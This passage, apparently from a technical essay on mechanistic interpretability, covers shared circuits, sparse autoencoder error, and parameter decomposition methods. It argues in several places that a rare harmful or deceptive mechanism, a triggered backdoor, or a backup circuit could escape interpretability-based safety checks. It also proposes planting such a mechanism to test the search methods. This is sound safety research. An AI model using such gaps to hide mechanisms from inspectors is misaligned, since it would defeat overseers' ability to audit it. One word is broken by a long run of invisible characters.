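Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence that circuits for different prompts share parts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route through the graph computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. The model combines them to get 95. Ameisen and colleagues examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found 2,931 latents that were prominent on these prompts in the 18-layer model. The virtual weights between these latents formed a more general version of the graph for a single sum, and most of the connections made sense. Many of the latents apply to a whole family of sums. For example, one that detects final digits of 6 and 9 can help with both 36 + 59 and 16 + 29.

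The same study shows why some conditions need parts of their own. Suppose a latent adds a contribution from each number and activates if the total is above a threshold. To detect a sum of 5, it must activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two problems contain the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs have the same combined total. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too, so the latent also activates for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, and the transcoder showed latents for particular combinations of digits. The 10,000 sums have only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, so the list of combinations stays short. A task that depended on combinations of ten digits could need a much longer list.

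Interventions mostly supported this account of addition. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic, so understanding the parts didn't always let them predict the output. Two-digit addition is also small enough to test on every input, so this example doesn't show that a graph of shared parts can replace exhaustive testing on a larger task.

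Circuits also overlap across languages. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post on Anthropic's work, the software developer Willison notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Circuits for different languages shared components but passed different signals between those components, and these differences correlated with how similar the languages were.

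The two findings are compatible, because how much circuits share depends on what researchers count as a part. Two circuits can use the same attention heads for different purposes, so a short list of heads that a model uses in every language would leave out much of what differs between circuits. Smaller parts, such as latents or signals, let researchers see these differences, but there are more of them to list.

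### Backups and competing explanations

Some parts of a circuit may go unnoticed because they act only when another part fails. Suppose latent A activates at strength 1, latent B computes ReLU(1 − A), and the output is A + B. The output is normally 1 + 0 = 1. Removing A activates B, so the output is still 1. Removing B alone also changes nothing, since B was inactive. A researcher who removed one latent at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would reduce the output to zero.

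B is a backup for A, and an attribution graph for a normal prompt would omit B. This is a serious gap for a safety check because if A led to a harmful answer, a prompt that suppressed A would activate B and produce the same answer. Testing every pair of latents would find this backup, but there are far too many pairs to test, and a backup could have its own backup.

Parts can also work in parallel, as Ameisen and colleagues often observed in their graphs. They argue that a mechanism may therefore be important even if the model can produce the same output without it. This is one reason they judge a graph by whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions, and not only by whether each part is necessary.

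When several mechanisms work in parallel, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a network has to detect when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. It contains two groups of neurons:

| | Neither on | One on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first group counts the inputs, using the same fold as before, and the second compares them. The network averages the two results and outputs "yes" if the average is above ¼. Either group is enough, because removing the other lowers the average from 1 to ½ when the output should be "yes" and leaves it at 0 otherwise. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could return either group, and testing the four possible inputs wouldn't show which explanation was better.

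The choice matters once inputs go beyond the tested range. If a reached 2 while b stayed at 0, the first group would give 0 and the second would give 2. The full network would average these to 1 and answer "yes". Someone who had found only the first group would have predicted the output correctly for every original input, but would confidently predict "no" here.

The choice of transcoder can produce a similar disagreement in a real model. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to match Copenhagen with its country, as Zagreb is matched with Croatia. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. With the cross-layer transcoder, latents in the first layer replaced the chain.

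The shorter graph is easier to read, but only the longer one shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though both graphs account for the same answer. Researchers therefore have to choose a method before counting circuits, and the count will depend partly on that choice.

### Combining many prompts into one circuit

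Researchers could avoid a separate graph for every prompt by looking for one circuit that covers a whole task. Yin and colleagues do this by recording latents on many inputs and using regression to fit one set of connections to all of them, rather than merging separate attribution graphs. The length of the result therefore doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

A single set of connections is a good summary only if the connections stay roughly the same across inputs. Suppose one latent raises another by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The best single weight is zero, so the regression finds no connection. If the first latent raises the second by 1 only in the 1% of contexts where a certain attention head attends to it, the best weight is about 0.01, which the penalty on small connections would probably remove. In both cases, the summary would omit the condition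 that determines what the network does. Yin and colleagues describe their circuits as a conservative map of the strongest dependencies that complements graphs for individual prompts.

Averaging the graphs has a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues note that one score, which combines virtual weights with the latents' activity, is close to an average of attribution graphs over many tokens but leaves out connections that pass through attention. A variant of this score made the strongest connections much easier to interpret, but they concluded that it depends heavily on which latents are active together. Much of the useful information therefore came from when the latents were active rather than from the fixed connections between them.

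### Are the conditions most of the mechanism?

One hopeful reading of these results is that a language model has a limited stock of parts and reuses them in many contexts, so new prompts mostly rearrange parts that researchers already understand. The results on addition fit this reading well. Another reading is that most of the mechanism consists of the conditions that determine which parts act together, and that these are harder to understand than the parts themselves.

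The model must use shared rules to set the conditions for nearly all patterns, because it can't store a separate fact for each one. A trillion-parameter model has room for only about 10¹³ bits, while recording even one independent yes or no for each of 10⁵⁵⁰ patterns would take 10⁵⁵⁰ bits. This rules out the worst version of the explosion, but the rules could still be as simple as the folds or take up most of a trillion parameters.

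Most of the evidence for reuse comes from methods that would tend to find it whichever reading is right. Attribution graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they show what the selected parts do but omit much of how those parts were selected. The successful examples come from the minority of prompts that researchers could explain, and addition is an unusually regular task. The hopeful reading may still be right about most of what a model does on ordinary text, but these studies don't yet support it for a whole model.

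Researchers could test whether a limited set of circuits covers ordinary use by tracing more and more prompts and counting the new connections each one adds. If the total levelled off across varied text, that would be good evidence that it does. It would be weaker evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a latent for deception affects the model's answer only when one particular attention head attends to it, and the head never does on the sampled prompts. The connection would be missing from every graph, and a researcher could rule it out only by working out what could make the head attend there.

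## What the extracted features leave unexplained

A list of circuits could also miss a harmful mechanism because the latents don't capture it at all. No dictionary reconstructs a language model's activations perfectly, and the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Researchers can measure the average size of this remainder, but they know much less about what it contains.

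### Two measures of the error

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as the share of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If a token's activations differ from the mean by (3, 4) and the dictionary reconstructs this difference as (3, 2), the error is (0, 2), and the share unexplained for that token is 4/25, or 16%.

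The other usual measure is the rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Many papers convert this rise into a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with all the activations set to zero. Zeroing the whole residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 after zeroing, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 has recovered 98%.

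Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, show how misleading this percentage can be. They trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls so slowly with extra compute that a small rise can cancel the improvement from most of the compute used in training.

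The two measures can also give different results. Shi and colleagues describe a model in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### A floor under the error

Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4, using the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. They found that the share of variance unexplained followed a power law plus a constant. For a dictionary of D latents with 128 active at once, their fitted formula is approximately

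error ≈ 2.14 × D^−0.22 + 0.177

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't:

| Latents | Share of variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 |

The last two rows extend the formula far beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, so they are not forecasts. They do show how little a larger dictionary would help if the formula still held. Halving the constant would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, but the formula applies only when few are active. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

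Gao and colleagues had not expected the constant. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, which is very hard for a dictionary to learn. Results from Shi and colleagues support this possibility. Doubling a dictionary's size reduced the error by about 16% on activations from the small model GPT-2, but by only about 3% on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions.

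The constant can't be an absolute limit, since a dictionary with latents pointing in almost every direction could closely reconstruct any activation using one latent at a time. But if the activations pointed in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, reducing the error to 0.18 this way would take about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ latents, a list as unmanageable as the list of inputs.

### What the error contains

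Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used public dictionaries for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They excluded the early tokens in each passage because those are easier to rebuild, which left about 247,000 sets of activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

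They first tried to predict the error from the original activations with a single linear map. To see why this might work, suppose the activations are the sum of two perpendicular features and the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is then exactly the second feature's contribution, and a fixed matrix that deletes the first direction will compute it. The autoencoder can also introduce errors of its own that no linear map can fully predict, for example when a latent's threshold keeps it off even though its feature is weakly active.

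The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A separate linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70–95% of the variance in that length. We would expect this if the error consisted mostly of missing features nearly perpendicular to each other. A missing feature present at strength s adds s² to the squared length, and the dot product of the activations with s times its direction is also s².

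The part that the map couldn't predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, however, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. For layer 20 of the larger model, with about 60 latents active, their fitted curve gives a total error of 0.31 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.25 for one of 131,072. Nonlinear error was about half the total in the smaller dictionary, so it would have been about 0.16 in both dictionaries. In other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

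Three further tests suggested that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned:

- Its squared length was harder to predict from the activations than that of the linear part.
- A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and written descriptions of its latents were about five percentage points less accurate.
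- Both parts affected the model. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The differences between the two new autoencoders are small, so these results don't rule out missing features in the nonlinear part. The last test shows that the nonlinear part matters to the model's predictions, but not why. Engels and colleagues suspect that it is mostly mistakes the autoencoder introduces. They checked their method on artificial activations, made by adding noise to a dictionary's own output, and its estimates closely tracked the amount of noise. The method failed a similar check with random directions, so it depends on structure that real activations may not have.

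If the autoencoder's mistakes came mainly from setting its latents to the wrong strengths, choosing the strengths better should remove them. Engels and colleagues tried a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of latents on each input. It reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The mistakes may therefore lie in the dictionary's directions, or the nonlinear part may contain something else.

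Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore uneven across the text, and enlarging the dictionary does not remove whatever makes some contexts difficult.

### Curved features and the search for a cause

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for a cause in the shape of the activations. They analysed 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of the same two Gemma models. Larger dictionaries helped some layers more than others, and measures of the activations' shape predicted this variation better than a layer's depth did. They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial shapes. Adding latents brought slower improvement when the shapes had more dimensions, and the largest dictionaries had a larger error when the shapes were more curved.

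A dictionary can approximate a curved feature with a series of flat pieces. If a straight line replaces an arc of one radian on a circle of radius 1, the largest gap between them is about 0.12. Splitting the arc in half reduces the gap to 0.03 but takes twice as many pieces, and shapes with more dimensions need even more. Shi and colleagues point out that curvature can therefore mean that reducing the error takes a very large number of pieces, even when the error has no true floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors in only a handful of layers, because most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes in common, which is too few to tell a floor from a slow decline.

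These results confirm that the remaining error has structure and doesn't come only from training too small a dictionary. Curvature is a more reassuring explanation than hidden mechanisms, because the dictionary might contain latents for the curved feature that represent it imprecisely. But a correlation between shape and error across layers doesn't show what the error contains on any particular input.

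### Comparing the error with random changes

If the error were harmless noise, replacing the activations with their reconstruction should affect the model no more than a random change of the same size. In an early experiment on GPT-2, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of that size. This seemed to show that dictionaries were losing something especially important.

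Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the choice of comparison partly explained the gap. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, so a completely random direction lies mostly where there is normally little change for the model to respond to. They repeated the experiment on about two million tokens and confirmed the original gap. They then used more realistic random changes, such as the difference between the activations of two unrelated tokens, scaled to the same length as the error. In the middle layer they studied most closely, these changes affected the predictions almost as much as the reconstruction did, though the match was less close in some other layers.

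The errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful, but they still do some harm. If features are directions, the difference between two real sets of activations is a mixture of real features, so a reconstruction that disturbs the model as much as such a difference could easily have lost some features. Lee and Heimersheim also compared averages over all tokens, which could hide a small number of very damaging errors.

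### Errors in graphs and across layers

Attribution graphs match the model's output exactly only because they include the reconstruction errors as nodes. *circuit-tracer*, a public package for making these graphs, calculates each error node's effect on later latents and on the output, as it does for latents and tokens. But error nodes have no incoming connections, so a route traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches one.

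To see how much of the explanation depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues calculated a replacement score, the share of the total strength of routes from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. Shi and colleagues compare the scores for two kinds of transcoder with the same total number of latents, both trained on the 18-layer model:

| | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
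|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average number of steps in a route | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Even with the better transcoder, 39% of the influence passes through error nodes, which nobody has explained. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 comes largely from shorter routes, which have fewer steps where an error node can occur. If every step had the same chance of avoiding one, that chance would be about 76% for the separate transcoders and 81% for the cross-layer transcoder. The shorter routes may not match the model's own steps, as the two graphs for Copenhagen showed.

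Removing the error nodes shows how much the circuits rely on them. Shi and colleagues report that in another study of circuits made of latents, removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and feed-forward layers disrupted it less.

The errors also accumulate when researchers replace several layers at once. An error in the first layer changes the input to the second, so the second layer's transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on and adds its own error. Even though Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward layers, their largest replacement model, run without its error terms, gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of prompts.

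Each replaced layer can look quite accurate even when the whole model agrees with the original only half the time. If 18 replaced layers each had an independent 96% chance of preserving the most likely token, all 18 together would preserve it about half the time, and 100 such layers would preserve it about 2% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly errors could add up.

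Agreement on the next token may also overstate how much of the computation the replacement model has captured. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model that best approximates its full output. They found that a small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A replacement model could therefore predict the same next token as the original while missing much of what the original does, including anything that affects only unlikely outputs.

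### A mechanism on one token in a billion

Even a very small average error would not show that the latents had captured everything. Suppose a model contains a harmful mechanism that is active on one token in a billion, and a dictionary misses it completely. If tokens have similar variance, leaving that token entirely unexplained would raise the average share of unexplained variance by at most one billionth, from 0.2 to about 0.200000001. The model's average loss would also barely change. If the reconstruction raised the loss on that token by 20, a huge increase, the average would rise by only 0.00000002.

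The token probably wouldn't appear in the test data anyway. Engels and colleagues tested their predictions on 97,000 tokens, which would have about one chance in 10,000 of including it. A sample would need about three billion tokens to have a 95% chance of including it.

A dictionary is also likely to miss such a mechanism. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, it would need about a billion alive latents to capture the mechanism, and the GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million. The GPT-4 dictionary's 40 billion training tokens would have included the mechanism about 40 times, but these examples would have barely affected the average error that training reduces.

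The mechanism could still matter a great deal in practice. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day would activate it about a thousand times a day, and an attacker who knew the trigger could activate it on every request. An average error of 0.2 could also contain 200 million such mechanisms, if each were active on a different billionth of the tokens and accounted for all the variance there. An error of 0.001 could still contain a million.

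Checking the error on each token separately can still miss an important mechanism, because important computations can account for little of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split the activations for a concept into a small component, with a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When the researchers swapped the small component for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in only 5%. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. If a harmful mechanism were equally compact, missing it might raise the error on its token from 0.20 to about 0.26, which might not stand out from ordinary variation.

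### Could the error be harmless?

None of this shows that the error contains hidden mechanisms. Some of it could be noise that doesn't affect later layers, and some could come from the autoencoder's inaccuracies. If a latent should have a strength of 1 but the autoencoder gives it 0.8, the missing 0.2 is part of the error, even though the feature is already on the list. Some of the error could be dense structure, meaning information spread over many directions and present on most tokens. A sparse dictionary represents this badly because it can use only a few latents at a time.

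The error can't be only noise that has no effect on the model's output, because adding back either part of it improves the model's predictions. But the improvement might come entirely from correcting the strengths of known latents, so we can't tell from the rise in loss whether a mechanism is missing or a known one is described imprecisely.

To separate these possibilities, a better test would first adjust the strengths of the active latents to remove as much of the error as possible, then swap the remaining errors between unrelated tokens and check whether the model's behaviour changed. Swapping noise should make no difference, so if the swap changed the answer on particular prompts, the errors would contain information that the latents had missed.

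This test would need to search for the prompts on which the exchange matters most, because an average over ordinary text would hide a rare mechanism. Researchers could check the search by training a model with a known mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger, making a dictionary that misses the mechanism, and seeing whether the search finds it when it isn't given the trigger. If it does, finding nothing in another model would be stronger evidence that no such mechanism was missed, though the search could still have failed to reach the right prompt.

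Dense structure might fail the test even though no single hidden feature is responsible. The list would then need a different kind of entry, such as a whole subspace with a description of how later layers use it. Adding more latents would not be enough, however little compute it took to train them.

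## Counting mechanisms in the weights

Dictionaries of latents leave an error because they reconstruct activations, which differ on every input. Some researchers instead split the weights, since these stay fixed across inputs, into components that add up to the original network. In this approach, called parameter decomposition, they look for components that each do one job, so that only a few are needed at a time.

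Suppose a layer receives two numbers and doubles both. Its weights form a 2 × 2 table with 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This table is the sum of two others, one that doubles the first number and one that doubles the second. If the second number is zero, we can delete the second of these tables without changing the output.

Requiring the components to add up to the weights doesn't by itself limit the length of the list. An n × n table of weights has room for only n² independent components, but the list can also include mixtures of those. For example, a single weight of 1 can be split into a component of 1 for French text, a component of 1 for English text and a remainder of −1. These add up to 1, and the French component alone gives the right result on French text, but the network doesn't distinguish French from English. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and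 colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, which has one component for every training example and one more to make up the difference. That list would be as uninformative as a dictionary with one latent per example. A useful method therefore needs a stricter rule for what counts as a component.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a set of weights as large as the network. Training pushes the components to sum to the original weights, and penalises components that spread over more layers, or have a higher rank, than necessary.

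To make each input use few components, APD runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the components with the largest estimates, runs the network with only those weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original. The researcher chooses in advance how many components to keep, on average, for each input.

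Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. In one that stores features in overlapping directions, like the triangle, APD found one component for each feature. It also found one for each function in the network that uses 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to 100 features, and in a version that spreads those neurons over two layers. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the 50-neuron network may not compute in superposition, so this is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

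APD doesn't scale, because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. Ten thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would contain 280 billion numbers. The results also depend heavily on how many components the researcher keeps, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model. APD also relies on gradients, which measure the effect of a small change, and this can differ greatly from the effect of removing a component. For example, if an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change barely affects it, but a large one might redirect it completely.

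### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the components much smaller in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads a signal along one direction and writes it along another. In a 768 × 3,072 matrix, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to describe instead of 2.4 million.

SPD also tests whether the network needs a subcomponent. A small auxiliary network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance, g, between 0 and 1, from how strongly the input activates it. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1 and checks whether the output has changed. If g is 0, the subcomponent should make no difference to the output at any strength from zero to full. If g is 0.95, SPD can weaken the subcomponent by at most 5%. Training penalises high importances,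 so a subcomponent should have a high importance only if the output depends on it.

The split into French and English fails this test. The English component is supposed to be unimportant on French text, but leaving it on at full strength doubles the result.

SPD did better than APD on the same small networks. Given 20 subcomponents for a network that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD used five. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer that passes the two dimensions through unchanged. APD failed on this modified network, while SPD used only two subcomponents for the added layer. A transcoder could divide such a layer into more and more latents.

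The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions:

| Part of the network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the neurons | 100 components, one per function | 100 subcomponents, one per function |
| Weights out of the neurons | About 100 components, one per function | 50 subcomponents that act together as one |

Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD kept the wrong number of components, but they had not been sure beforehand what the answer for the outgoing weights should be, so the comparison is not a clean test. SPD's result also depends on how strongly training penalises importance. A weak penalty gave several subcomponents for each function, and a strong one split the outgoing weights into about 100 pieces, as APD had done. In deeper networks, the results varied with the random starting values. The researchers also had to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms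 themselves, which they could do only because they knew what the network was for.

### The largest model decomposed so far

As of October 2026, the largest language model with a published decomposition of all its layers appears to be the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices containing about 28 million of those parameters and left out the embeddings, which convert tokens to activations and back.

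The VPD method adds an adversary to SPD. When unimportant subcomponents are set to random strengths, their small effects mostly cancel, as interference between features does. Random tests can therefore miss the combinations in which these effects all add up. VPD searches for such combinations during training and adjusts the subcomponents to withstand them.

This makes it easier to combine explanations of different prompts. Suppose one set of subcomponents reproduces the output on one prompt and another set does so on a second. If the subcomponents that are unimportant on a prompt can be included in any combination without disrupting its output, the two sets together will still work on both prompts. Attribution graphs have no such guarantee, because each one holds its own prompt's attention pattern fixed.

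VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available. It ended with 9,972 alive, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss with different choices of subcomponents, and compared it with the loss that the original model had reached at earlier points in its training:

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
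| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model is therefore only as good as it was after 12% of its training when it uses just the roughly 205 subcomponents it is supposed to need. That is a large loss, though similar to the one from replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the percentages for different models may not be comparable.

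When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive, meaning they acted at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that a list of parts can have a fairly definite length, at least in a small model. The exact length still depends on the definition of "alive", and the earlier figure of 9,972 used a different one.

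VPD also gives a short list for attention. In the model's second layer, 15 subcomponents that form queries and 48 that form keys were alive, which makes only 720 pairs. One pair causes attention to recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed that pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong. A list of heads would have split this mechanism across several entries.

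As a further check, they hand-edited a subcomponent that acts on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon. They changed what it writes so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and the side effects. They had picked an easy case, where a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

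### What the remainder could contain

The subcomponents don't have to sum exactly to the original weights, because VPD puts any difference into a remainder that it treats as unimportant on every input. This remainder is a fixed set of weights that researchers can inspect, unlike the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

They would still have to inspect it, along with the subcomponents that count as dead. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of up to 768, so together they can have a rank of up to 18,432. The 9,972 live subcomponents each have rank one, so their sum has a rank of at most 9,972. If the matrices have full rank, the live subcomponents must therefore leave out part of the weights. That part has little effect on ordinary text, but it could include a rare mechanism. VPD counted a subcomponent as alive only if its average importance was above one in a million. A mechanism that was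 essential on one token in a billion, and did nothing otherwise, would have an average importance of one in a billion and count as dead.

The unimportant subcomponents are also not as harmless as VPD requires. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. Replacing the model's predictions with equal probabilities for all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8.

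These combinations never occur when the model runs normally, because all its weights are at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be undesirable. They reason that an adversary can always exploit a little random interference from unused circuits, so a method that allowed no interference might have to reject good short descriptions. They suggest requiring robustness only to the combinations that researchers are likely to use. That is sensible for explaining ordinary behaviour, but a claim about all inputs would also require showing that no prompt could make the same small effects add up.

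### Larger models, one matrix at a time

The VPD team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use on models people care about, in an announcement read aloud on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Another group's results from later that year give reason for doubt. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix from each of three larger models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B.

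The ASPD paper tested whether each component had a recognisable purpose by giving a language model four passages on which the component acted and one on which a different component acted. The language model had to find the odd one out. For components of Gemma, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% of the time with VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. The paper attributes VPD's poor result partly to its training signal, which comes from Gemma's final output and has to pass back through many layers.

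ASPD instead trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also learns a sparse dictionary of the model's activations, and each latent switches one component on or off. Cao and colleagues omit VPD's requirement that components remain harmless in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. But that requirement prevents the list from growing with the space available. For a GPT-2 matrix with 2.4 million weights, ASPD used 24,576 components, which contain about 94 million numbers, 40 times as many as the matrix. The method that works better on larger models therefore no longer ties the length of the list to the parameter count, and it may divide mechanisms as finely as an autoencoder divides features.

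### How many circuits fit in one network

Decomposing a particular network gives an estimate of how many mechanisms it has. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, who both worked on APD, had asked in 2024 how many small networks could fit inside a large one if only a few ran at a time. Researchers call this arrangement circuits in superposition.

The number of weights in a network limits how many circuits it can hold. A circuit with d neurons in each layer has about d² weights per layer, and a network of width D has D². If the circuits are unrelated and all weights have the same precision, at most about D²/d² circuits can fit. If each circuit had its own neurons, only D/d would fit. For a network of width 4,096 and circuits of width 16, the limit is about 65,536 circuits if they can share neurons and 256 if they can't.

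Noise can greatly reduce the larger number. Suppose we store each circuit's signals along random directions and add up all the circuits' weights. Part of the active circuit's signal leaks into another circuit, passes through that circuit's weights and leaks back at about d/D of its original size. With T circuits, these leaks typically add up to √T × d/D of the signal, so they become as large as the signal when T reaches D²/d², the same limit as before. Keeping the noise to 10% requires a T a hundred times smaller, or about 655. With ten circuits active at once, T has to be about 66, and giving each circuit its own neurons would work better.

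This estimate is for one layer and assumes no attempt to clean up the noise. Thresholds could remove some of the noise, but errors from earlier layers would add to it. The details are easy to get wrong. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues thank Linda Linsefors for correcting earlier work on these interference terms.

One toy construction, called ping pong superposition, fits 64 circuits into layers of width 21 if only one circuit is active at a time. A matrix between two such layers has 441 weights, or about seven per circuit. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same starting or ending neurons, and the sum of each group is still a rank-one matrix. Separating the circuits in a group would not reduce the number of active subcomponents, so a method that only minimises that number could list eight mechanisms instead of 64.

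Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some language-model decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They added a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active, which makes VPD more likely to separate such jobs, but they don't think it covers every way a rank-one subcomponent can be complicated. An inspector who recognised only one of a subcomponent's jobs could approve it without noticing that another was harmful.

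### Networks trained with few weights

Developers could also train networks whose mechanisms are easier to list. In 2025, a team led by Leo Gao trained transformers in which most of the weights have to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the circuit for a task should be smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes this weight-sparse training among the methods that make networks interpretable by design.

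Sparse we ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​ights hold less information. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 17,000 connections, or four per neuron. Recording which weights are nonzero takes about 190,000 bits, and recording their values at 16 bits each takes another 270,000. The full matrix holds 268 million bits, nearly 600 times as many. By Adler and Shavit's counting argument, the sparse layer can compute far fewer independently chosen features. To hold as much information at the same density, it would have to be about 24 times as wide, with nearly 600 times as many entries. Hardware that doesn't skip the zeros would do nearly 600 times as many multiplications. Real models may not use all the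 information their weights can hold, so the actual increase could be smaller.

Having few connections also doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, and neither did removing superposition. A claim about a sparse network would apply only to that network, so developers would have to deploy the sparse network instead of a dense one.

### From a list of components to an explanation

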